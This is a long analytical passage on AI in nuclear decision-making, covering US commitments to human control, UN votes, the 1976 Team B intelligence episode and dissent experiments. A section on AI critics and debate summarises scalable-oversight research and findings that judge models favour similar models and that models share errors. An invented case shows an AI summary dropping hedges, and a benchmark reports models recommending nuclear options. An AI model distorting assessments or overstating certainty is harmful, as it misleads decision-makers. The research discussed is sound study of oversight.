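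### China, Russia and the others

Outsiders know far less about the other eight nuclear-armed states. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) writes that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries are racing to add AI to their nuclear command systems, but names no Chinese or Russian system. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns against such a race. An Irregular Warfare Center article cites research by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) on China's use of AI in managing warships, but that isn't evidence about nuclear command.

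According to TWZ, Neuman told a 2025 conference that the United States would lose if it failed to consider AI. How urgently it needs to do so depends partly on what rivals are doing, which the public cannot check. Fears of falling behind can be mistaken, as fears of a missile gap were in 1961.

| Use of AI | Country | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreting data at Strategic Command | United States | In use |
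| Intelligence analysis and planning for conventional war | United States | In use |
| Cybersecurity of NC3 | United States | Work under way, extent unknown |
| Screening out false missile tracks | United States | In development in 2024, present status unknown |
| Decision-support tools for nuclear commanders | United States | In development in 2024, present status unknown |
| Combining satellite, radar and intelligence data to find threats | United States | Proposed |
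| Routing orders and predicting maintenance in NC3 | United States | Proposed |
| Choosing nuclear targets | United States | Unknown |
| Any use in nuclear command | China, Russia and the other six | Unknown |

### How an outside assessment reaches a president

Shanahan thinks the danger people discuss most, a machine with the authority to launch, is well understood and fairly easy to forbid. He is more worried that AI elsewhere will create "false confidence" in the information leaders use. A decision to use nuclear weapons follows a long process that draws on conventional sensors, intelligence reports and ordinary computer networks. AI in any of these can affect the decision, and the people making it may not know AI was involved.

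He gives two examples of such tools. One is the image-recognition software of Project Maven, a Pentagon program that began in 2017. The other is a language model that staff use to define a problem or analyse a mission. An invented case shows how their output could travel:

1. Image-recognition software in a conventional intelligence unit labels some trucks as mobile missile launchers leaving their base.
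2. Three offices mention the launchers in their reports, each relying on the same label.
3. A staff officer asks a language model to summarise the week's reports. The summary states that three sources agree, and drops the word "probably".
4. Nuclear planners, who use no AI themselves, take it as their starting point that the enemy is dispersing its missiles.
5. The President receives three options, all of them designed for an enemy that is dispersing its missiles.

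Suppose the planners began with no view either way, and that a report of this kind is right 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Three independent reports that agree would give odds of 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or a probability of about 98%. Three reports that repeat one label count as only one, so the probability is 80%. Planners who treated them as independent would think they had less than a 2% chance of being wrong when the true figure was 20%.

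Staffs made mistakes like this long before AI. The Army's case for missile defence in the 1960s rested on intelligence projections that contained an assumption nobody had pointed out. Shanahan concedes that some of the effects may not differ much from past ones. But many offices can now use the same model, so the same fault can appear in reports that look independent.

Shanahan warns that an AI assessment could plausibly distort a nuclear option, but he does not document a case in which one did. Agahi offers a parallel from conventional warfare. During the war with Iran, the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets. On 28 February 2026 a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi treats the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence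 behind them. The military's use of AI in the campaign does not by itself show that AI identified the school as a target.

Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, add that an AI model's recommendations can "appear more objective than human assessments", so people under pressure may rely on them too much. The experiments on automation bias only partly support this, since Israeli military personnel trusted human intelligence officers more than an AI system. But in Shanahan's scenario, nobody has to trust a machine, because the assessment looks like the staff's work by the time it reaches the President.

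Above all, Shanahan wants military and intelligence leaders to start detailed studies now of how AI affects nuclear decisions, both inside NC3 and in the systems around it. At a minimum, he wants staff to report any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A label saying only that AI was used would soon become useless if every office used AI for something. The planners in the example would need to know that all three reports depended on the same software.

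### The case for using AI

The officers who want AI argue that time is short. A president would have tens of minutes at most to respond to an incoming attack, and perhaps much less. Satellites and radars also collect more data than analysts can read, and Cotton spoke of terabytes of it that would "otherwise hit the floor". Agahi notes that technical failures caused several past false alarms. Software that recognised a faulty sensor within seconds would give everyone more time to think.

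Cotton's example of drafting options in minutes is less persuasive. If missiles will land in twenty minutes, a reply in two hours is too late, so the President has to choose from plans prepared in advance. A two-hour wait does little harm in a crisis that lasts for days. Drafting options quickly would help most between these extremes, when the prepared plans no longer fit and the situation is changing by the hour.

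Delay can also be useful. One panellist at the Federation of American Scientists meeting argued that a slower response can help calm a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy and other human contact. Cotton's two hours would give an officer some time to ask whether the President's request made sense. AI would preserve that time only if someone set aside the saved hours for questions.

People at the meeting disliked the division into "pro-AI" and "anti-AI" camps and instead sorted the possible uses of AI into eight groups: research, monitoring, decision-making, planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces, and directing forces. They considered research among the less risky uses but thought decision support could carry extreme risks. Few people in either camp object to maintenance uses such as predicting when a radio will break.

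Planning is harder to classify by risk. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* lists it with maintenance as an area where AI could make nuclear operations safer and more efficient, as long as people still exercise judgment in critical decisions. The Federation's list of lower-risk uses includes maintenance, limited monitoring, help with verifying treaties and the search for cyber weaknesses, but not planning. Kimball would ban any use of AI to select targets for nuclear war plans.

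A rule that permits AI in planning but not in decisions would allow very different tasks. Software could check whether two bombers would arrive over the same target at once, which is arithmetic that an officer can verify. It could also propose which targets would persuade an enemy to stop, which is a strategic judgment.

The same difference limits what testing can achieve. Rose expects "robust testing, validation" and oversight to reduce the risks. That is realistic for missile detection, where developers can compare a new signal with the infrared signatures of earlier launches, but there are no earlier cases for testing advice on how an enemy will react to a nuclear strike. Even for missile detection, Mennesson and Harjani warn that data are scarce and that a system may do well in simulations but struggle in real operations. Agahi, citing SIPRI, adds that software can detect a launch without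 understanding the political situation that would show whether it was a threat.

### What governments have promised

The five nuclear-armed states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises are Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. All five have stated in writing that humans will stay in control, but their wording differs.

| Commitment | Key words | Does it cover the analysis behind a decision? |
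|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" | Yes, where it is "critical" |
| China and the United States, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
| US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" | No |
| UN General Assembly resolution, December 2025 | "human control and oversight" of NC3 systems | Only inside NC3 |
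| Russian report to the NPT conference, May 2026 | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" | Unclear |
| US report to the NPT conference, 2026 | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes |

When Presidents Biden and Xi met in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government reported this in its own account of the meeting. Scharre and Depp call the agreement a valuable first step. It covers only the decision, so a president who read nothing but AI-written analysis and then personally chose to launch would still comply with it. The two leaders also agreed to develop military AI prudently but did not say what that meant for nuclear planning.

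The American law makes it US policy that AI must not compromise the requirement for human action when the military carries out a president's decision. This protects against a launch without orders, but it does not cover how the president reaches a decision.

By contrast, the 2022 statement covers the analysis behind a decision, because it includes the word "informing". The three governments did not mention AI in it or define "critical" or human involvement. An aide who reads an AI assessment and forwards it could therefore count as involved. In the hypothetical missile launcher case, people were involved at several points, but none of them noticed the fault.

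American officers use "human in the loop" in two senses. Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara of the Air Force meant that the President will always decide whether to use a nuclear weapon. Neuman meant staff who make sure that the data passing through the system are "exactly right". Neither sense would require anyone to question the assumptions in the analysis. For example, the choice of 1,000 missiles would still have been political even if the data in McNamara's calculations had been perfect.

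The broader wording has also proved easy to drop. The State Department included it in a 2023 draft declaration on military AI, but Shanahan points out that the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The United States returned to the broader wording in its report to the 2026 NPT conference, where it promised a human in the loop "in all cases". A later administration can replace that diplomatic report, whereas the narrower promise is written into law.

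The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) had already said that none of the main international efforts dealt adequately with decision-support systems. An article in War on the Rocks likewise argues that keeping AI from controlling the weapons does little to reduce the real risks of an unintended launch. "Little" seems too strong, since a ban on automated launch removes the worst case with almost no downside, but the ban does not address the route that worries Shanahan.

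### The votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, a resolution on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. The resolution, which is not legally binding, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those with AI. It urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

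The preamble comes close to addressing slanted analysis when it expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments" and misleading outputs from biased systems. But the demands that follow apply only to NC3 systems, so they would not cover an intelligence tool outside those systems, even if its output shaped every option the President saw.

No nuclear-armed state voted in favour. Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani report several of their reasons:

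- Russia thought it premature for the Assembly to take up the issue before the nuclear-armed states had discussed it among themselves.
- Britain, France and the United States objected that the text did not reflect the potential benefits of AI for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar.
- Pakistan said that the resolution missed risks outside NC3 and ignored differences in how states manage and disclose their systems.

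These votes do not show that the governments want machines to decide. Britain and France had already promised human control of the actions that inform a decision, as the resolution notes. Their complaint about benefits has some basis, because the text mentions opportunities for AI only in disarmament and risk reduction, not in better warning. Pakistan's first objection is the most relevant to Shanahan's argument, although a state that wanted a wider resolution could have voted for this one and asked for more.

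The United States also changed its position on military AI in general. It supported a broad resolution in 2024 but opposed a similar one in committee in November 2025, when 166 states voted in favour and five against. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation feared a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The resolution led to three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026, *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*). Kimball called the talks inconclusive a month later.

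### Who decides that a model is neutral

The promises of human control barely address which AI models a government may buy. American procurement policy does, and it uses the language of objectivity.

In July 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, truth-seeking, requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that has distorted models. It allows exceptions for national security systems, so it may not apply to the most sensitive nuclear work.

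The government argues that it should not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Planners need accurate answers, and a developer's hidden preferences would be an especially harmful built-in premise. Critics, including Senator Markey, objected that the order would reward companies for avoiding answers the administration disliked. Officials also make a political choice when they decide which judgments count as ideological.

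The Pentagon went further in its AI strategy of January 2026, which the Federation describes as "AI-First" and as treating adoption as a race. In the strategy, the Pentagon rejects models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers, and calls for benchmarks of objectivity as a main criterion for buying models. It also wants AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", so that suppliers cannot forbid lawful military applications.

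One argument for that last rule is that elected governments, unlike software companies, answer to voters. But the law leaves much open. The 2024 act protects human action in carrying out a nuclear order, but asking a language model to design a limited nuclear strike would not violate it. The specialists who met in February suggested that AI companies set their own "red lines" against AI in launch authority. The Federation also pointed to that month's dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over the company's safeguards as a sign of what happens when the two sides disagree. Kimball doubts that executives who profit from AI can be relied on to restrain it, so company rules are at best a partial check.

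A test of objectivity makes sense for factual questions, such as the range of a missile or the text of a treaty, because testers can mark the answers. They cannot mark an answer about whether to threaten a nuclear strike in the same way. The eight models in the CSIS benchmark recommended nuclear options in 8% to 23% of their answers, and no neutral standard shows which rate is right. A Pentagon official could see the lowest rate as ideological reluctance, while an arms control advocate might suspect that the model with the highest rate was trained on too much Cold War strategy.

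One provision of the executive order would help critics of either kind because it lets suppliers show compliance by disclosing the instructions they give a model, along with their specifications and test results. These documents could expose an instruction to favour restraint or force, but they would be less useful for detecting a tendency the model had absorbed from its training text.

If the Pentagon certified models as objective because they got the facts right, a planner could still choose the certified model whose output best supported the planner's preferred strategy. The planner could then truthfully tell the President that the options came from a model that had passed the objectivity test.

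## Team B and the use of rival analysts as a check

One way to check a conclusion that suits its users is to give the same evidence to a second group of analysts. The United States tried this method, which officials called competitive analysis, in 1976. Three outside panels, known collectively as Team B, reviewed the secret intelligence on Soviet strategic forces while the government's analysts, Team A, wrote that year's National Intelligence Estimate, the official assessment for the President.

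### Who asked for a second opinion

The idea came from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the body of outside advisers that later investigated the VRYAN model. Its members thought the estimates had understated Soviet progress, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978). In August 1975 they asked President Ford to authorise a competing analysis. William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, held them off. In a letter that December, he worried that the board would give Ford "a very erroneous impression" of the estimates' accuracy (*Briefing Notes, Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid-1980s*).

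The board asked again in April 1976. By then George Bush had replaced Colby, and hard-liners in the Republican Party were challenging Ford's candidacy. Pulcini (2022) writes in *Breaking the ONE*, a history of the estimates, that Ford gave in to this pressure.

George Carver, a senior official responsible for the estimates, had objected in a 1976 CIA memo, *PFIAB Study*. He quoted a paper by three board members who thought an estimate's technical accuracy mattered less than whether it showed a busy decision-maker the range of possible threats. They also said that one purpose of an estimate was to support budget requests in Congress. Carver concluded that the board wanted a list of everything unpleasant the Soviet Union might do, without judging how likely each item was. He argued that a president with limited money could not insure against the whole list and would be "at the mercy of technical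 shamans".

Carver nevertheless helped draft the ground rules, which Cherne sent to Bush in *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*. Both sides would see the same information, write separately, exchange drafts, defend them in person and comment on each other's revisions, without seeking a compromise. A panel of senior officials who used the estimates would then judge the experiment.

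### The three panels

One panel studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, another studied defences against low-flying bombers, and the third studied Soviet strategic objectives.

Roland Herbst told a joint meeting in September that the accuracy panel thought Soviet guidance instruments were better than the official estimate assumed, but that nobody had data on the quality of the guidance systems in two of the main new missiles. The air-defence panel expected American bombers to have great difficulty getting through, but had more data than it had time to evaluate. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found these technical exchanges the most rewarding, with real give-and-take between the teams.

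"Team B" usually refers to the panel on objectives, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. Its other members and advisers included Daniel Graham, a retired general who had run the Defense Intelligence Agency, and Paul Nitze, a veteran official and critic of arms control talks with Moscow. The panel's report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), which the CIA later released, states that the organisers had "deliberately selected" people known to take "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat. They were to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates suggested.

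The panel first met on 18 August. According to the minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), the members agreed that their product would be a "lawyer's brief" and that the official estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as the belief that the Soviet military effort was basically defensive. Their library of documents would not be complete until five days later. Outside experts were due to brief them in mid-September, and Pipes planned to write the draft the following week. The members had settled much of their criticism before they reviewed the evidence together, but this does not show that they ignored it, since several already knew the earlier estimates well.

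### How the panel on objectives argued

The panel mainly accused the estimators of mirror-imaging, which means assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and nuclear weapons as a deterrent. According to the panel, the estimators had attributed the same view to Soviet leaders without saying so. They relied on "hard" data from satellites and listening devices, which showed how many missiles Moscow had but not why it wanted them. The panel asked them to give more weight to "soft" evidence such as Soviet history, doctrine and speeches to party members.

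The panel was right to identify a built-in premise and ask the estimators to defend it, but it then substituted a premise of its own. It wrote that all the evidence pointed to an "undeviating" Soviet commitment to global hegemony, and it interpreted ambiguous facts accordingly.

Team B called Soviet work on hardened command posts clear evidence that the Soviet Union wanted to fight a nuclear war rather than accept mutual deterrence. But a country that only wants to be able to retaliate also needs command posts that survive an attack, so the work was weak evidence of Soviet intentions.

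The panel's reasoning about submarines was worse. It knew that the Soviet Union had spent heavily on new ways to detect American missile submarines without using sound, but nobody had seen a working system. The panel found this "difficult to understand" and suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed one. Finding nothing should have made a deployed system seem less likely. If an analyst starts with a 50% belief that a system exists, and a real one would escape notice 60% of the time, a search that finds nothing should lower that belief to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 38%.

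The panel was fairer about the Backfire, a new bomber that may or may not have been meant to reach the United States. The panel acknowledged that the Soviet Union had few tanker aircraft and had practised little refuelling, which suggested targets in Europe and China. But it stressed what the aircraft could do if refuelled, and forecast perhaps 500 of them by early 1984. According to *It's Time to Bench Team B*, an article by the campaign group POGO, the Soviet Union had deployed only 235 by then.

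### What Soviet records showed

The best later evidence on missile accuracy comes from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party leadership on the defence industry. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, compared these papers with American estimates. The figures below give the radius within which half the warheads should land, so a smaller number means a more accurate missile.

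| Soviet missiles with separately aimed warheads | US estimate before Team B | US estimate afterwards | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, from 1974 | 470 m | about 400 m | 650–700 m |
| Improved versions, from 1979 | 280 m | 220–280 m | 350–430 m |

The original estimate had already overstated the accuracy of the first missiles. After the panel challenged it, the agencies moved further from the truth. The Senate committee had praised the technical panels for their exchanges with the agencies, but those exchanges did not improve this estimate because neither side had the data it needed.

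A simplified calculation shows why accuracy matters. If a warhead destroys a silo whenever it lands within a distance R, and half of all warheads land within a distance C, the chance that one warhead succeeds is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²). With an invented R of 400 metres and two warheads per silo, the chance of destroying it is:

- 75% if C is 400 metres;
- 63% if C is 470 metres;
- 36% if C is 700 metres.

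Podvig does not think the change from 470 to 400 metres mattered much by itself. The larger errors came when the agencies also overestimated the improved missiles. In 1981 they estimated that the Soviet Union could destroy 75 to 80% of America's Minuteman silos, using two warheads on each. Podvig calculates that it barely reached that level in 1991. In the meantime, fear of such an attack, known as the "window of vulnerability", helped to justify new American missiles.

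Podvig also finds that the Soviet program put more effort into surviving an attack than into accuracy. The Soviet Union hardened silos, developed mobile missiles and built systems to send orders during an attack, but dropped a plan for guided warheads that would have been far more accurate. This supports his view that the main goal was retaliation, although missiles that can survive an attack can also be used to strike first.

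Interviews with former Soviet officials give some support to Pipes's panel on objectives. The Pentagon commissioned the interviews for a 1995 study, which *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) published and summarised. The officials said, as the panel had, that the Soviet Union had sought superiority, especially in land-based missiles, and had kept the option of striking first if an American attack seemed imminent.

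But the officials said the reason was fear of an American first strike and of falling behind. A 1968 Soviet Defence Ministry study found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it attacked first. The 1995 study concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how far Soviet leaders were deterred.

The interviews also undermine the panel's inference of Soviet intentions from the size of the build-up. Soviet arms manufacturers had so much influence that they delivered more weapons than the armed forces asked for, and officials worried that cuts would cause unemployment. The officials interviewed may have wanted to make their old policies look defensive, and Andrew Marshall, who sponsored the study and had briefed Team B in 1976, was not fully persuaded that the manufacturers had that much influence. Still, Podvig reaches a similar conclusion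 from documents.

### The case for Team B

Senators Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Malcolm Wallop defended the exercise in separate statements attached to the Senate report. Their best argument was the record of the 1960s. In 1964 the official estimators saw no reason to believe that the Soviet Union wanted to match the United States in intercontinental missiles. By 1970 the Soviet Union had at least 1,254 of them, according to figures Podvig published, compared with 1,000 American Minuteman missiles. Wallop complained that the estimators kept adopting new reassuring positions as the Soviet force grew, while analysts who disagreed got only "little footnotes".

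Moynihan therefore thought it reasonable to choose critics. He wrote that anyone running the experiment in 1962 should have picked people who had doubted the missile gap. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends Team B's critique and argues that some of the faults it identified persist in American assessments of adversaries.

The estimators had earned this distrust, but by 1976 their errors were no longer all in the same direction. From 1975 to 1979 they forecast 6,500 to 9,000 warheads on Soviet land-based missiles by the mid-1980s, while Soviet planners, according to Podvig, wanted 6,200 to 6,500. One participant in the September joint meeting had warned that periods of underestimation and overestimation tend to alternate. A team chosen to correct past errors may therefore start work just as estimators begin to err in the opposite direction.

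Senator Gary Hart disagreed with Moynihan and called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the armed services already helped to write the estimate and could record dissents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the way the organisers chose the objectives panel had "predetermined" its outcome, but it supported outside review in principle and declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. Wallop, who defended the team, reasonably objected that nobody can assess an estimate's quality without asking whether it is accurate. The evidence that has since emerged counts mostly against the team.

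### When a rival team tests a conclusion

Team B met one condition for a fair test, since both sides had access to the same evidence. It did badly on three others.

Choosing analysts with strong views is not always a mistake, since courts learn from lawyers who argue for one side. But if a team would almost certainly have reported a greater threat whatever the files contained, a president learns very little from its conclusion, and only its arguments can count as evidence.

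Nobody appointed a "Team C" to argue that the estimates exaggerated the threat. The Senate committee noted that this put the agencies in the role of "doves", although their analysts held a wide range of views. Suppose the agencies' best estimate of some Soviet force is 100, and a team of pessimists says 140. An official who splits the difference gets 120. If a team of optimists had also been asked and had said 60, the average of all three would be 100. Inviting only the pessimists would therefore raise the official's number by a fifth.

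The debates were also uneven. The agencies sent fairly junior specialists to argue with prestigious and articulate opponents, so the audience may have been judging confidence and rank as well as evidence.

Under the rules, a panel of senior officials was to review the experiment. The CIA listed this review among the remaining steps in a status note, and said in a letter sent with the finished estimate that the experiment was incomplete. By then, someone had leaked Team B's conclusions to the press. President Carter abolished the advisory board in 1977, and the Senate committee reviewed the procedure a year later. Even the planned panel would not have been fully independent, because its members used the estimates and some had budgets that depended on them.

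Team B is a fairly clear case of sponsors choosing analysts to supply a conclusion the sponsors already held. The analysts were not necessarily dishonest. They seem to have believed what they wrote, and the opening pages of their report disclosed how they had been selected, although newspaper readers did not see those pages.

The exercise's influence is harder to measure. The committee rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate around "180 degrees", and the agencies had already become more pessimistic in 1975. However, according to Podvig, the panel's conclusions influenced later estimates, which described a Soviet goal to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war".

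### What experiments show about dissent

Intelligence agencies now teach several ways to challenge a conclusion. A red team attacks a plan or reasons as the adversary would, a devil's advocate argues against the group's view on request, and structured analytic techniques take analysts through fixed steps. Marchio (2026), in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges*, traces many such reforms to the 1970s. He writes that many of these early initiatives disappeared and agencies had to rediscover them after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the Iraq War.

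In some experiments, organised conflict has improved group decisions. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared groups that made strategic decisions by consensus, with a devil's advocate, or through dialectical inquiry, in which one side builds a rival plan from opposite assumptions. Both kinds of conflict led to better recommendations than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry was best at bringing out assumptions. But members of the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and more willing to work together again, which helps explain why organisations let methods based on conflict lapse.

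Sincere dissent seems to work better than playing devil's advocate. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups everyone had privately preferred the same option, while others included a real dissenter. Half the groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to reduce the groups' bias towards seeking information that supported their favourite option. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) likewise found that an authentic dissenter stimulated people's thinking more than any of three versions of a devil's advocate. People can easily discount an objection if they know the speaker was told to make it.

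Team B's members sincerely disagreed with the official view, which counts in their favour, but among themselves they were more like the groups in which everyone preferred the same option. Adding two or three people who thought the estimates were about right or too gloomy might have improved the report more than any change to the debates with the agencies.

The evidence for structured techniques is weaker. The best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses, in which an analyst lists the possible explanations, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and looks for evidence that rules some out. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work on a problem with known probabilities, either with or without the technique. Analysts trained in the technique skipped some of its steps. The technique had mixed effects on confirmation bias, the tendency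 to favour evidence for what one already believes, and may have made judgments less consistent.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) also found that analysts who used the technique were slightly less accurate than those who did not. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging them across analysts, helped much more, cutting the average error by 61%. The adjustment might, for example, change an analyst's probabilities for two rival explanations from 70% and 50% to 60% and 40%. But averaging removes only the errors that differ between analysts, so it would not have corrected an assumption about Soviet motives that they all shared.

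Researchers have rarely tested whole red teams in this way, partly because few organisations would work through the same plan twice, once with a red team and once without. None of these experiments involved a decision about nuclear weapons.

### AI critics and debaters

A language model can criticise a plan at any time and has no career at stake. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to find faults in computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. Officials cannot test a reported flaw in a deterrence plan the way a programmer can test a reported bug, by running the code.

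In AI debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this method on questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

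In these debates, the story contained the right answer and debaters could quote it, an advantage that a debate about nuclear strategy would lack. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions. Judges did better with a debate than on their own when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. When both had the same information, the results were mixed. An adviser and a president who have read the same file on Chinese intentions are closer to the second situation. A debate could still show them which assumptions each side needs, but one side may win only because it argues better.

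Asking several AI models is no substitute for a challenge from rival analysts. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues studied more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different developers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges also favour models similar to themselves.

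Averaging advisers' estimates helps less when their errors are correlated, and a standard formula measures the loss. If the errors of n advisers have an average correlation of r, averaging their estimates reduces error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For eight models with a hypothetical correlation of 0.5, that is 8 / 4.5, or about 1.8 independent advisers. A thousand such models would be equivalent to slightly less than two. An official who wants an independent second opinion would do better to look for different evidence, or a person with different training, than to add a ninth model.

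### Testing the question as well as the answer

A rival team that accepts the original question may miss the most important choice, which is what question to ask. Team B was told to consider whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were *more* ambitious than the estimate said. Able people could probably have made a good case that those aims were *less* ambitious too. A language model can write either case in seconds, so a persuasive case is almost no evidence that its conclusion is true.

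A red team can test the question in four steps:

1. Before seeing any answer, its members write down the goal, assumptions and options that the question takes for granted.
2. They write a reversed version and a version with a wider choice of options.
3. Different people or models answer each version from the same evidence, and the team keeps every answer.
4. For each important fact, someone who does not know which answer the sponsor prefers estimates how likely that fact would be if each answer were true.

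The last step would have exposed the problem with using the hardened command posts as evidence of Soviet aims. If a Soviet Union bent on victory was 90% likely to build them, and one that wanted only to retaliate was 85% likely to, discovering them should hardly have changed anyone's mind.

In the American review of 2026, a red team that followed these steps would go beyond the ranking of limited nuclear options and ask whether any of them leaves the country safer than a conventional response or no strike at all. Its sponsor would have to allow that question.

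## Designing an advisory process that exposes political choices

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board pressed for the Team B exercise in the 1970s, but by 1990 it no longer wanted rival teams. In its report on the Soviet war scare, it recommended that the government's own analysts set out each serious interpretation of the evidence and the danger of wrongly dismissing it.

### Weighing the harm of being wrong

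The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board criticised two intelligence estimates from May and August 1984, in which analysts declared that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of imminent conflict. Deep in the May estimate, the analysts conceded that the Soviet fear might be real, but they did not explain the possible consequences for the United States if their overall conclusion was wrong.

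The Board called its remedy comparative risk assessment. Analysts list a small number of interpretations and give each one two weights. One is the rough probability that the interpretation is correct, and the other is the risk to the country of wrongly rejecting it. For the war scare, the Board suggested three interpretations:

- Soviet leaders were spreading propaganda to slow the American military build-up and divide the United States from its allies.
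- Soviet politicians were exaggerating the American threat because of a power struggle or to excuse a weak economy.
- Soviet leaders really believed that the United States wanted decisive superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

The Board accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought propaganda or a power struggle more likely than fear. But if the fear was real and American commanders ignored it, a provocative exercise could have brought war closer.

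The Board did not put numbers on its example. The ones below are invented.

| Interpretation | Probability | Harm if wrongly rejected | Probability × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Power struggle | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 |
| Genuine fear | 0.2 | 100 | 20 |

The least likely interpretation accounts for about 95% of the total in the last column. A president who heard only the most likely interpretation would be thinking about propaganda, which has the smallest figure in that column.

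If there is a 0.2 probability that the fear is genuine, and the harm would then be 100, the expected harm is 0.2 × 100 = 20. That can justify a precaution, though it does not make the fear any more likely to be genuine. Suppose that scaling back a military exercise would prevent all of this harm but do 5 units of harm on the same scale, through lost training and worried allies. The precaution is worth taking because 20 is more than 5. If the harm from a genuine fear were 20 instead of 100, the expected benefit would be only 0.2 × 20 = 4, and the exercise should go ahead unchanged.

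### Who signs the harm figures

The harm of 100 combines a factual estimate with a value judgment. It might be the product of a 1% chance that the mistake leads to nuclear war and a judgment that such a war would be 10,000 times as bad as falling for propaganda. Analysts can use evidence, however thin, to argue about the 1%. But the 10,000 depends on questions such as how much foreign lives count and what an ally's freedom is worth, which intelligence officers have no special authority to decide.

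An accountable official should therefore choose that number and sign it, and analysts should then vary it. In the example, genuine fear stays at the top of the list as long as its harm is above 3, so almost any plausible value gives the same ranking. The decision about the exercise changes at a harm of 25, so officials don't need to settle whether the figure is 50 or 500, but they do need to settle whether it is 10 or 100, because those two values lead to different decisions.

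An official who wants more weapons could abuse this method by attaching an enormous harm to an improbable threat, which would justify almost any precaution. George Carver of the CIA feared something similar in 1976, when he objected that members of the same Board wanted a list of unpleasant possibilities without probabilities. Adding probabilities helps, but nobody can reliably distinguish a 1% chance of an unprecedented event from a 0.1% chance, and choosing one over the other changes the result tenfold.

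The KGB could have used the same arithmetic to defend its search for signs of an American attack, since an attack was unlikely but would have been catastrophic. Analysts should therefore also estimate the harm each precaution could do. Scaling back an exercise is unlikely to frighten an adversary, but putting nuclear forces on alert might.

### Why the Board rejected competition

Under the Board's method, the same analysts have to take every interpretation seriously, and the president can see that the question is still open. The Board wrote that it was not arguing for "competitive analyses" or more dissenting opinions, and it did not want estimates to come from a "governmental debating society" in which rival institutions showed off their skill as advocates. When each team defends one conclusion, the reader has to choose one or find a compromise between them.

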